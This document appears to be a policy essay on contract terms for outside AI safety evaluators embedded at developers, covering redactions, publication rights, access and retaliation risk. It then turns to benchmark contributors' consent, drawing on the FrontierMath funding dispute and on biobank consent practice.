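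A veto can mislead readers even if every published report is honest. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews, five of them unfavourable, and the developer vetoes three of the unfavourable ones. Five of the seven published reviews (71%) are then favourable, compared with 50% of all ten. Oostrom found this kind of selective publication in drug trials. Readers can detect it only if the evaluator is allowed to disclose at least that each review took place.

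### Redactions

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, appeared on 18 September 2026, shortly after several developers' chief executives called for outside evaluators inside their companies. It proposes allowing redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, personal privacy, security and public safety.

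Anthropic could have justified its November redactions under that list. Information that helps rivals catch up is intellectual property, and people who think AI is advancing too fast may also think releasing it endangers the public. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. An assessment of how fast a company is improving its models will nearly always depend on trade secrets, so a narrower list of permitted reasons might not have prevented the redaction of much of METR's evidence.

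FAR.AI applies a stricter test to its own decisions. It may hold back a result to prevent a clear safety harm, such as revealing a software flaw before anyone has fixed it, but not to protect a particular company from competitive harm. It rejects contracts that restrict its right to publish insights. However, that right covers only insights that disclose no confidential information, and its confidentiality agreements often prevent it from discussing its tests of unreleased models. METR accepted heavy redactions in November but still published its main conclusions about a company's internal work, and FAR.AI's rule would not necessarily have produced a more informative report.

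A list of permitted reasons also does little if the developer alone applies it. Anthropic announced a new arrangement with METR on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the arrangement doesn't let Anthropic veto findings and lets it require redactions only in predefined categories of sensitive information. But Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories. The November report describes a broader right, to redact any non-public information, though METR began that assessment two months before the announcement.

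The two sides could send disputed passages to a lawyer or retired official they both trust, who would sign a confidentiality agreement and rule within a week. If the developer refuses this arrangement, the evaluator should at least be able to mark a redaction as disputed. A reviewer who saw both the full and redacted versions could also check whether the redactions clustered around unfavourable findings, which would be the best sign that the developer was misusing its right to redact.

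The forum's letter also asks for a time limit on the redaction process. Without one, a developer could keep reviewing a report until its findings no longer mattered. Findings about AI become outdated quickly. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 appeared nearly seven weeks after it made them. By then, METR had published a more recent assessment based on much more internal information, and it directed readers to that assessment. A contract can also limit how long each redaction lasts. A valuable secret training method may become common knowledge within a year, and the evaluator could then restore the passage.

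A developer loses little when readers are told that it removed something, and Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators always indicate whether redactions are material to their conclusions. For example, METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts of a 2025 risk report by Anthropic and commented on the redactions in its review. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. If a contract forbids such statements, a heavily cut report can look complete.

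The right to describe redactions has limits. METR found some of the November redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect. An evaluator could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand that it may always state at least a missing passage's general subject, its importance to the conclusions, and whether it made the risk look higher or lower. Readers would learn more from the last item than from a statement that the evidence was important.

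Even a full description is a poor substitute for the evidence. Six weeks before the November assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's report and form their own views. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She argued that published evidence lets other companies copy good safety practices, brings in scientists who gain less from rapid AI progress, and makes it harder for developers to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. She thought a careful reader of METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in could interpret it about as well as she could. Readers of the November assessment could not do the same, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

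Confidentiality clauses should also allow private warnings. The forum wants evaluators to have prompt and unfiltered communication with a developer's board. Charnock and colleagues propose taking serious unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body, and particularly serious ones to government if other mechanisms fail. An evaluator that may speak only to its contact at the developer might discover an urgent danger and not be allowed to warn anyone able to act on it.

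### Ownership, public comment, payment and termination

Evaluators may not notice a weak ownership clause until they start their next project. If a developer owns all the work product, it may own the test questions and the software for running them as well as the results. The evaluator then can't use the test on a rival's model, or publish a correction if it later finds a mistake. FAR.AI sometimes assigns the intellectual property in contracted work to the client, which may be reasonable for private consulting but is bad for a test that the evaluator hopes to make a public standard. OpenAI's contract with Epoch AI for the FrontierMath benchmark raised a similar question about who owned the problems.

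An evaluator that signs a broad confidentiality agreement risks losing its freedom to comment on public models. Suppose it privately tests a model in March, the developer releases the model in May, and the evaluator finds a dangerous flaw using an ordinary customer account in June. The developer could argue that the evaluator knew where to look because of the confidential work. FAR.AI promises never to sign an agreement that would jeopardise its freedom to comment on publicly available models. An evaluator should keep dated records of its public tests so that it can show where each finding came from. Outsiders might notice that an evaluator had lost its freedom to comment if it published on every major release except those of one company.

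A payment clause has to cover more than the fee. The forum's letter rules out any "payment or other reward" that depends on the findings, and METR's case shows why "other reward" matters. Anthropic paid METR nothing for the November assessment but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. A clause that mentioned only money would not stop a developer from punishing an unpaid evaluator by cutting off its tokens after seeing a draft.

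Termination clauses get little attention while both sides are getting on well. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so the change is not evidence that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. But METR gave the public no answer to the important question of whether the company devotes enough of its computing to safety.

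METR could disclose the change, so readers know that part of the plan was dropped. Under the weak termination clause in the table, a developer could cancel a whole assessment as soon as it saw an alarming draft, and nobody outside would hear about the draft or the cancellation. The evaluator needs publication rights that continue after the contract ends. It also needs a right to payment for work already done, or the developer could withhold payment as leverage.

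### Access and the choice of questions

An evaluator can have full control of its report and still lack access to the evidence it needs. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They also recommend that the developer grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it share that reason with the evaluator. A contract could also let the evaluator publish a list of refused requests. Readers could then tell whether the evaluator had looked for a danger and not found it, or had been unable to examine it.

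Evaluators disagree about how a contract should define the questions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, partly because auditors in other industries do something similar. Cotra thinks that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to check cleanly, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She prefers open-ended investigations, which are more like ordinary science.

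This disagreement affects the contract. If an evaluator may examine only listed claims, the developer can keep it away from a subject by making no claim about it. Under a purely open-ended brief, the developer can dismiss any unwelcome result as outside what it agreed to. A contract could list the claims and also reserve a share of the time for questions the evaluator chooses. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months of work. Reserving one fifth of that would give them almost five person-months to investigate anything they found that the contract had not anticipated.

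### The evaluators' conditions and the companies' arrangements

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company keeps some information private because malicious actors could use it, and other information, such as details of computing and training, because it is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

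OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. It agreed that Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work, which Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as an essential part of the pilot. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), a commentary on all four agreements, quotes more of the terms. The table compares both companies' arrangements with the main conditions in the forum's letter.

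| Condition in the letter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators keep editorial control | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo Research will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations |
| Narrow redaction | Predefined categories, which Anthropic itself applies | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
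| Openness about terms and access | METR could disclose redactions and their importance in November | Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Several evaluators | METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with Hugging Face in early talks | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access like that of highly privileged employees | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the evaluation |

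Anthropic comes closer to the condition on access. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the agreements give evaluators less than the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September. METR, for example, can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one large training run and the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

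Apollo Research also accepted an unusual restriction on interviews. It can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. The rule has a sensible purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or may be guessing about another team's work. But one reason to put evaluators inside a company is to hear things its official documents leave out. For example, an engineer might admit that her team routinely ignores a monitor's warnings, and OpenAI could then decline to confirm it. Apollo Research can disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know that information was missing.

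The heads of Transluce and FAR.AI and a member of METR's policy staff signed the forum's letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce and METR were among the organisations that agreed to work with OpenAI on narrower access than the minimum set out in the letter. They may have been right to agree, since a limited pilot can lead to a better agreement and the alternative may have been no access at all. But a developer will have little reason to meet the minimum if evaluators accept less. Evaluators could strengthen their position by agreeing with each other on one or two terms that they will all require before signing.

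The right to disclose the terms, including refusals and redactions, is a good one to negotiate for. Disclosure reveals no trade secrets, so a developer has few good reasons to refuse, and it lets readers give less weight to a report written under bad terms. Most of what outsiders know about the weaknesses of METR's agreements comes from METR's own notes.

### Fear of losing access

A developer that has signed good terms for one assessment can still decline to arrange another. METR acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An unpaid evaluator has almost as much reason to worry about this as a paid one. METR's donors and staff support it partly because it has inside access to developers, which only the developers can grant.

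A simple calculation shows how this could affect a report without any threat. Suppose an evaluator is deciding whether to include a critical passage. Let *B* be the value of publishing it, *V* the value of future access, and *p* the extra chance of losing that access because of the passage. The evaluator has a reason to leave the passage out if

*p* × *V* > *B*

Suppose an evaluator values future access at 100 and publishing a particular passage at 3, and thinks publishing it would add 5 percentage points to the risk of losing access. The expected loss is 5, which is more than the passage is worth, so the evaluator cuts it. It might even believe that the cut serves the public, because it can do more good with continued access. It might also be wrong about the 5%, and the developer may never have considered retaliating.

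METR's record offers some evidence against this worry. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low. It criticised the analysis of a staff survey and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR's staff were nevertheless working inside the company by August, and Anthropic announced wider access in October.

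However, METR agreed with the February report's conclusion, and in November it again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. It criticised Anthropic's reasoning and reporting, which is much less damaging to a developer than a finding that it should withdraw a profitable model. Nobody yet knows whether an evaluator would keep its access after publishing a finding like that. The record also comes from an evaluator that kept its access, and an organisation that lost it early would have published fewer reports to study.

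A developer that retaliates against an evaluator risks bad publicity. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised to host evaluators, and journalists would notice if either expelled METR after a critical report. Less famous evaluators have less of this protection. A developer can also retaliate in ways that are hard to see, such as answering questions more slowly or offering a narrower scope for the next evaluation.

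Contracts can lower *p*. In its letter, the forum asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, when evaluators use reasonable methods and reach unflattering conclusions, and for funding that would continue in such cases. Retaliation is hard to prove because a developer that doesn't renew a contract can always cite security or the demands on its staff. A fixed term that covers several reports would help, since the evaluator could publish criticism without immediately facing a renewal. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Under a two-year agreement with quarterly reports, an evaluator would publish about eight before renegotiating. The contract could also require the developer to give its board written reasons for ending the arrangement, and allow the evaluator to publish them.

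Using several evaluators makes a soft report easier to detect only if their work overlaps. OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a different focus, so if one understated a problem, the others might have no evidence to contradict it. At least two should examine some of the same questions and, as the letter proposes, be free to explain where their conclusions differ. However, a developer with four partners can drop one more easily than a developer with a single partner, so *p* may rise for every evaluator even as readers get better information. Protection from retaliation therefore becomes more important as the number of evaluators grows.

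Legal rights of access would reduce the fear most. Charnock and colleagues point out that on-site inspection is common in nuclear power, banking and meat production, citing American statutes or regulations for each. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The working conditions are similar, but METR does not have comparable power, because it works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation.

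Current AI laws do not fully close that gap. Under Illinois's SB 315, a developer still chooses its own yearly auditor and can switch the next year. A stronger law would let a public body assign evaluators, decide disputed redactions and penalise developers that obstruct evaluators. It would also need to protect evaluators' right to publish, or those given access to evidence might lose the right to disclose it. Anthropic set 15 December 2026 as its target for proposing how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

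## Telling contributors who pays and how their work may be used

The people who write a benchmark's questions are not parties to the contract between the safety organisation and the developer paying for the benchmark, and they may never see it. That contract determines who will own their questions and how the developer can use them. FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI commissioned from Epoch AI, is the best-documented case of what can go wrong. More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for it, and many did not know that an AI company was paying.

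### How FrontierMath's contributors found out

Epoch AI recruited the mathematicians in 2024. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts their pay at roughly $300 to $1,000 a problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the confidentiality agreements they signed covered only the problems. Epoch AI also told them not to email the problems or work on them in shared online editors, in case the text leaked. A mathematician following these rules could reasonably assume that no AI company would see the problems, and most contributors reportedly expected only Epoch AI to use them.

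Epoch AI announced the benchmark in a November 2024 paper that did not mention OpenAI. The best models at the time could solve no more than about 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and reported that it had solved 25.2%. Epoch AI revised its paper the same day to thank OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". Readers could not tell from this that OpenAI had commissioned the problems, owned them and could read most of the solutions. Epoch AI apparently did not write to its contributors to explain this either.

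In mid-January 2025, a contractor who had worked on the benchmark complained on LessWrong that Epoch AI had withheld information from the mathematicians. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. He said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called on OpenAI to disclose whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly.

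An OpenAI employee replied that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1. According to a summary of the dispute by bruce, an Effective Altruism Forum user, the employee said OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after fixing o3's training data and had looked at the results only after choosing which version of the model to announce. If so, o3's score was probably genuine, but the statement did not cover later models.

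Within days, Epoch AI published the main terms of the deal in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all.
- It had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising.
- Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
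- Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

The 50 withheld solutions were meant to form a holdout set that Epoch AI could use to check OpenAI's scores. Besiroglu at first wrote as if this set already existed, but Elliot Glazer, the project's lead mathematician, explained that his team was still developing it and could not vouch for o3's score until they had used it. OpenAI had therefore announced its result before Epoch AI could check it on problems whose answers OpenAI had never seen.

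### Two explanations for the silence

Besiroglu first wrote that the contract specifically prevented Epoch AI from disclosing either who was paying or that OpenAI had access to the data. In its later clarification, Epoch AI said the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

Both statements can be true. The contract may have barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI but allowed it to mention "an AI company". Besiroglu's first statement supports this reading, because he added that Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians about funding from an AI lab without naming the lab. But anyone who read only that statement would have thought the contract stopped Epoch AI from telling contributors anything about the funding. The contract can't explain why some contributors heard about the funding and others didn't, or why nobody told the others in the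 month after OpenAI lifted the restriction.

There is no public evidence that Epoch AI hid the funding to keep mathematicians from refusing to contribute. Nobody may have been responsible for telling them, especially if the people recruiting mathematicians were not the people negotiating with OpenAI. An organisation can prevent this by making one named person responsible for the notice to contributors and starting recruitment only after that person has approved it.

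Besiroglu wrote that Epoch AI should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable part of the deal. If a developer insists on secrecy, the organisation can still tell contributors, "An AI developer that we cannot name is paying for this project and will see your problems." Most people who object to helping developers would then know enough to decline. If the contract forbids that sentence, the organisation can't recruit contributors honestly and should not sign it.

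### What Epoch AI told later contributors

Epoch AI promised that all future contributors would have access to information about industry funding and data access before taking part. It has kept this promise more fully in some of its later mathematics projects than in others.

| | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 (2024) | FrontierMath Tier 4 (2025) | Open Problems (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | OpenAI, after a pilot paid for by the investor Nat Friedman | OpenAI | Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, plus fees from OpenAI |
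| What OpenAI can see | All the problems and most solutions | 28 of 48 problems, with solutions | The public problems, plus the programs that check answers |
| What contributors could learn beforehand | Some heard that an AI company was paying | The event's website named OpenAI and described its access | A recruitment notice named no funder, but the project's website did |

In May 2025, Epoch AI invited about 30 mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend to work on Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. Epoch AI stated on the event's website that OpenAI was paying and had access to the problems "for evaluations", except for some that Epoch AI held out. This was a large improvement, because mathematicians who objected could decline to attend. But the notice did not cover who would own the problems, whether OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, or how often it could test unfinished models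 on them.

Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports a reward of $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve, at least seven times what contributors to the first set reportedly earned. The mathematicians again signed a confidentiality agreement. *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (Asok, 2025) notes that the agreement covered only information about the problems, so participants could discuss the event and its sponsor.

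Open Problems is a public set of questions that no mathematician has yet answered. A program called a verifier checks proposed solutions. The launch announcement, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, gives contributors valuable rights. Anyone who buys access to the verifiers must tell the contributor if a model solves their problem, and the buyer, the contributor and Epoch AI share the right to publish the solution. Contributors can keep working on their own problems. Epoch AI also committed to sell access on uniform terms and never exclusively. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI is the benchmark's sole owner, and OpenAI was the only buyer as of July 2026.

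Contributors write the verifiers, which are the part of the benchmark that Epoch AI sells to OpenAI. The proceeds help pay mathematicians, so some of the money contributors receive may come from OpenAI. Epoch AI advertised for contributors on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a popular mathematics channel. The advertisement described the kind of problem Epoch AI wanted, the steps involved and the paid contract, but did not mention Schmidt Sciences, OpenAI or the sale of verifiers. A mathematician could find all this on the project's website and might read about it in the contract, but the advertisement was long enough to include a sentence about it.

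Mathematicians can also run a test themselves. For the first round of the First Proof benchmark, the organisers posted ten problems online and gave AI companies and the public a week to solve them. They had no funding or formal grading process, and the Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check. They set up a nonprofit to run the second round. The people who chose the questions also set the rules, which avoids FrontierMath's main problem, but careful grading takes money and staff that volunteers may not have.

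### Evaluation, publication, training, tuning and marketing

A contributor who agrees to "support AI evaluation" might expect their questions to be used once on each new model, while the developer plans to run them every night. An organisation can avoid this misunderstanding by listing each possible use separately.

| Use | What happens | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Someone runs finished models on the problems to measure their ability | Joining the project is enough, if the notice names everyone who can run the test |
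| Publication | The organisation prints problems, solutions or authors' names | Explicit agreement for names, and for any problem the author may want to publish first |
| Training | A developer trains a model on the problems, the solutions or imitations of them | Separate, explicit agreement |
| Tuning against the test | A developer tests many unfinished versions and keeps the methods that score best | Separate, explicit agreement |
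| Marketing | A developer advertises its scores | Notice is enough for scores, but using a contributor's name or words needs explicit agreement |

OpenAI promised not to train on FrontierMath, but the promise did not address tuning. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* argues that a developer could use the problems to check how well a system grades a model's reasoning, then use that system to improve the model, without ever including the problems in the training data.

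A simpler form of tuning is to test several versions of a model and choose the one that scores highest. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, each of which would solve 25% of similar problems in the long run. On a test of 300 problems, the standard deviation of each score is √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 300), or 2.5 percentage points. If chance affects each score independently, the highest of the 20 will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above 25%, or nearly 30%. The developer could announce that score, but the gain would disappear on new problems. If some versions really are better, the developer can use the test to help find them, and the contributors will have helped make the model more capable.

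Evaluation can be hard to tell from tuning because both involve running a model and recording its score. The difference is how the developer then uses the score. A contract could limit tests to models that have finished training, cap the number of runs and require a log. Tests of dangerous abilities may need an exception, since a developer should want to know during training if a model has learned to write computer viruses. In that case, the contract could allow the developer's safety team to see the scores but withhold them from the people who design the training.

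Marketing is an easy use to overlook because a company can advertise its score without having access to the problems. Asok notes that many mathematicians worry about lending legitimacy to corporate projects, and that mathematicians' vague remarks that AI is good at mathematics could help companies avoid scrutiny. Contributors can't stop a company from advertising a true score, but anyone who would hate to see their work in a product launch should know beforehand that it may happen.

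### A notice contributors can use

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an observational study of experts working with AI developers, recommends that recruitment and consent forms state whether teams will use experts' contributions for training, evaluation or deployment. It also suggests licence-style agreements that state who owns the work and limit how it may be used, for example to research only.

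A notice of under 250 words can tell contributors who pays and how their work may be used. The example below is for the software-flaw benchmark described earlier, in a case where the nonprofit making the benchmark has negotiated better terms than the developer first offered. "Northgate" is an invented name.

> Northgate, a company that builds AI models, is paying us $1 million for this project and will own the problems. Northgate will see every problem and 240 of the 300 solutions. Our staff and two outside reviewers will see all the problems and solutions. No other AI company will see any that are unpublished. Northgate may test finished models on the problems and advertise the scores. It has agreed in writing not to use the problems, the solutions or anything derived from them to train a model or choose between versions of one. You can read those clauses before you decide whether to contribute.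 We will publish the scores of all leading models and ten sample problems, chosen with their authors' consent. We will print your name only if you ask us to. Until 1 September, when we deliver the set to Northgate, you may withdraw a problem and still keep your fee. After that, we can remove your name and stop using your problem in our own tests, but we can't guarantee that every copy will be deleted. If anyone proposes a new funder, owner, user or use, we will write to you first, and the change will not apply to your problems unless you agree. Our contract with Northgate guarantees this.

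The organisation should send the notice with the invitation, before contributors start work. A contributor who learns the terms after doing the work risks losing a fee by refusing them. Contributors should also be able to ask questions of someone who has read the contract.

The last paragraph of the notice is the hardest to honour. Northgate owns the problems, so the nonprofit can promise to protect contributors from new uses only if Northgate has agreed to restrict those uses. The nonprofit therefore has to draft the notice before it signs the contract, and check that it has the legal right to keep each promise.

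### Lessons from biobanks

Medical researchers have debated similar questions for decades about biobanks, which store people's blood, tissue and health data for future studies. Under study-specific consent, researchers ask donors again before each new study. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* describes the alternative, broad consent, under which donors agree once after hearing about the biobank's general aims, scope and governance. Researchers can then reuse the samples for anything within that scope, subject to other requirements such as an ethics committee's approval. Critics object that donors can't know the risks of studies nobody has planned yet.

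*Understanding Broad Consent* explains that some American rules let researchers obtain broad consent, instead of study-specific consent, to store and reuse identifiable samples and information. One condition, according to *Genomics, Big Data, and Broad Consent*, is that researchers must tell people whether anyone may use their samples for commercial profit and whether they will receive a share. To comply, researchers should settle issues such as who owns the data when they start working with a commercial sponsor.

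Some people are less willing to consent to research when companies may profit from it. In a 2016 study reported in *Genes, cells, and biobanks*, 68% of people were willing to give blanket consent, which covers any future use of their samples. The figure fell to 55% when companies might use the samples to develop patents and earn profits.

It also matters which company is paying. In an Australian study, *Commercialisation fears and preferred forms of governance*, one strong supporter of broad consent said commercial access would not change his mind if the companies worked in medicine. Others supported broad consent only conditionally because they were suspicious of industry. A mathematician might likewise write problems for one AI company but refuse to work for another. Telling contributors only that "an AI company" is paying does not let them make that choice, although it is far better than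 telling them nothing.

Vague descriptions can also drive people away. *If you give them your little finger* draws on interviews with people who had left HUNT, a Norwegian biobank. They felt that its broad consent was effectively blanket consent, because the researchers had not made clear what they would and would not use the data for. One interviewee, who said many kinds of research would have been acceptable, withdrew on realising that the researchers did not know what they would use the samples for. People who stayed in the biobank did not share this view, so the interviews show why some people lost trust but not how common that was.

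A mathematics problem is much less personal than a blood sample. It reveals nothing about its author's health, and medical research rules will seldom apply to it. *CausalT5k* (2026), which introduces a causal reasoning benchmark, reports that its dataset did not need review by a university ethics board. But contributors mainly care about what their work helps other people do, and many of the biobank donors had the same concern.

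Broad consent suits most benchmarks, provided its limits are clear. Asking every author before each new model is tested would be tedious, and few would object to one more score. Contributors can understand a scope such as "any company's finished models, for evaluation only", but "to advance AI research" is so wide that it amounts to blanket consent. Biobanks have an ethics committee to decide whether a new use fits the agreed scope, and benchmarks tend to lack an equivalent. Open Problems has an editorial board of three mathematicians, but its job is to judge how significant the problems are. An organisation could ask two or three contributors to rule on doubtful uses.

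### Withdrawal and fresh consent

A right to withdraw is simple to honour while the organisation still controls the work. *CausalT5k* (2026) reports that its student contributors could withdraw at any time and could choose whether to be named. Of 42 significant contributors, 38 agreed to be named. The project told contributors about the research, their role and how it would acknowledge them, but that list did not include which companies might later use the benchmark.

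A contributor can withdraw a problem completely only before the developer receives a copy. After that, the organisation can delete the problem from its own test and ask the developer to do the same, but if the developer has already trained a model on it, no one has a practical way to remove what the model learned. The organisation should therefore tell contributors the delivery date in advance.

A large benchmark can remain useful after contributors withdraw some of their problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a review in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, and it still uses the benchmark. If withdrawals changed the mix of subjects, an organisation could rescore old models on the remaining problems to keep comparisons fair.

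After corrections, a contributor's name may appear on a benchmark whose problems someone else has edited, and the contributor may be the person best able to spot a mistake in the new version. Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to share the full FrontierMath problem set, so the benchmark's authors could not simply have asked colleagues to check it for errors. A contributor agreement can give authors the right to see changes to their own problems and to remove their names if they disagree.

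Organisations need fresh consent when a change might have altered someone's original decision to contribute. *A review of the key issues associated with the commercialization of biobanks* gives the example of a public biobank that accepts private money after donors have enrolled, especially if the original consent did not mention the possibility. The equivalent for a benchmark would be a developer buying access to questions that contributors wrote for a charity. Organisations would also need fresh consent for a second buyer, a move from testing to training, or the sale of the whole benchmark, but not for a new model from the same developer.

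One interviewee in the Australian study thought that weekly requests for consent would be annoying. An organisation running a benchmark with 60 or 100 contributors can avoid this by sending few requests, each with a clear deadline and a link to the exact change. It should treat silence as refusal. It can then keep the problem that contributor wrote under the old terms or leave it out of the material it gives the new buyer.

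### Written limits and ways to check them

OpenAI's promise not to train on FrontierMath was verbal, and Epoch AI did not mention it in the clarification that set out the contract's other terms. Even a sincere verbal promise can fail, because the person who made it may leave or a new team may download the files without having heard of it. People can also disagree later about whether "training" includes choosing between unfinished models.

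Writing the promise down makes both sides define it. A useful example is *AILuminate* (2025), from MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces benchmarks. It lists several possible safeguards for its safety test, including signed agreements that prohibit developers from training on the test questions and licence terms with the same effect. Another is canary data, distinctive material planted among the questions. A model that recognises this material has probably trained on the questions.

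One FrontierMath contributor doubted that a written promise would be very reassuring, because outsiders would struggle to check whether OpenAI kept it. The objection is fair, but a written promise is still riskier to break than an unwritten one, because a whistleblower could point to a breach of contract. However, the contributors would have no contract with the developer, so they might be unable to act on a breach that the organisation preferred to ignore. The organisation's agreement with the developer could give them a right to enforce the limits themselves.

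Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI then had all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. Epoch AI withheld the other 53 solutions as a holdout set. On these tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results don't establish whether access to the solutions affected the scores.

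These results give no good evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, but they are too imprecise to prove that the company kept it. For Tiers 1–3, a rough 95% confidence interval around the ten-point gap runs from about −5 to 25 points. With 53 held-out problems, Epoch AI would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 21 points, but modest tuning could easily produce a smaller one.

The organisation can learn more from a holdout set by comparing models from different developers. Google and Anthropic have no access to any of the solutions, so if their models also did ten points worse on the held-out problems, those problems would probably just be harder. Choosing the held-out problems at random makes a difference in difficulty less likely. Glazer said Epoch AI would choose its first held-out problems at random from a larger set, according to Montti in Search Engine Journal.

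Withholding the whole problem is also safer than withholding only the solution. OpenAI can read the questions in the Tiers 1–3 holdout set, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them, but it can't do this for the 20 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI withheld entirely.

### Repairing a failure

Epoch AI handled parts of the complaint well. Besiroglu accepted responsibility within days, and Epoch AI published the main terms, promised to do better and began contacting the mathematicians individually. It has since disclosed OpenAI's access on the benchmark's pages and alongside new results. However, its clarification did not offer contributors a way to withdraw or have their problems moved into the holdout set. OpenAI owned the problems, so Epoch AI probably needed OpenAI's agreement to offer either.

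An organisation that discovers such a failure should write to every contributor before making a public statement, so that nobody learns about it from a forum. In the letter, the organisation should explain who paid, who has copies of the work and what they have done with them, and distinguish what it knows from what the developer has told it. It should stop sending new material to the developer until contributors have had time to respond.

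Contributors then need real choices. Some will be content once they know the facts. Others may want their names removed, their problems withdrawn or an assurance that the developer will delete its copies. A few may feel underpaid because they accepted a modest fee believing they were helping a charity. The organisation could offer them the rate it would have paid for openly commercial work, using the developer's fee if necessary.

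The developer should help with the repair, since it benefited from the silence. It can put a verbal promise in writing, confirm which models it has tested and allow the organisation to withhold more problems. If it refuses, the organisation should tell the contributors. Promising to be more open in future does little for people who have already handed over their work.

### What contributors to a capability test should expect

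Rute (2025), writing on a forum for mathematicians who use proof-checking software, agreed with critics that Epoch AI had made a huge mistake but thought they were being much too hard on it. Earlier benchmarks had mostly been public, so any company could train on them. On this view, anyone who writes a hard test for AI should expect developers to learn from it. Companies can see where their models are weak even from an entirely private test, once someone publishes the scores.

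The extra benefit to OpenAI may also have been small. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that the company could have made its own validation set or hired mathematicians directly, with little delay. One rough outside estimate put the cost of FrontierMath at $400,000 to $2 million, which OpenAI could easily afford. Another commenter replied that machine learning research is largely trying many ideas and keeping what works, so a good test a company can run whenever it likes is quite useful. Neither commenter had evidence about how OpenAI used the problems.

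One mathematician who contributed to FrontierMath guessed from the start that a company, probably OpenAI, was paying for it. They judged the project less favourable to safety than other research and drafted an email to withdraw, but never sent it. In hindsight, they thought staying was right because the work was a good learning experience, even if it was unclear whether its effects were good or bad.

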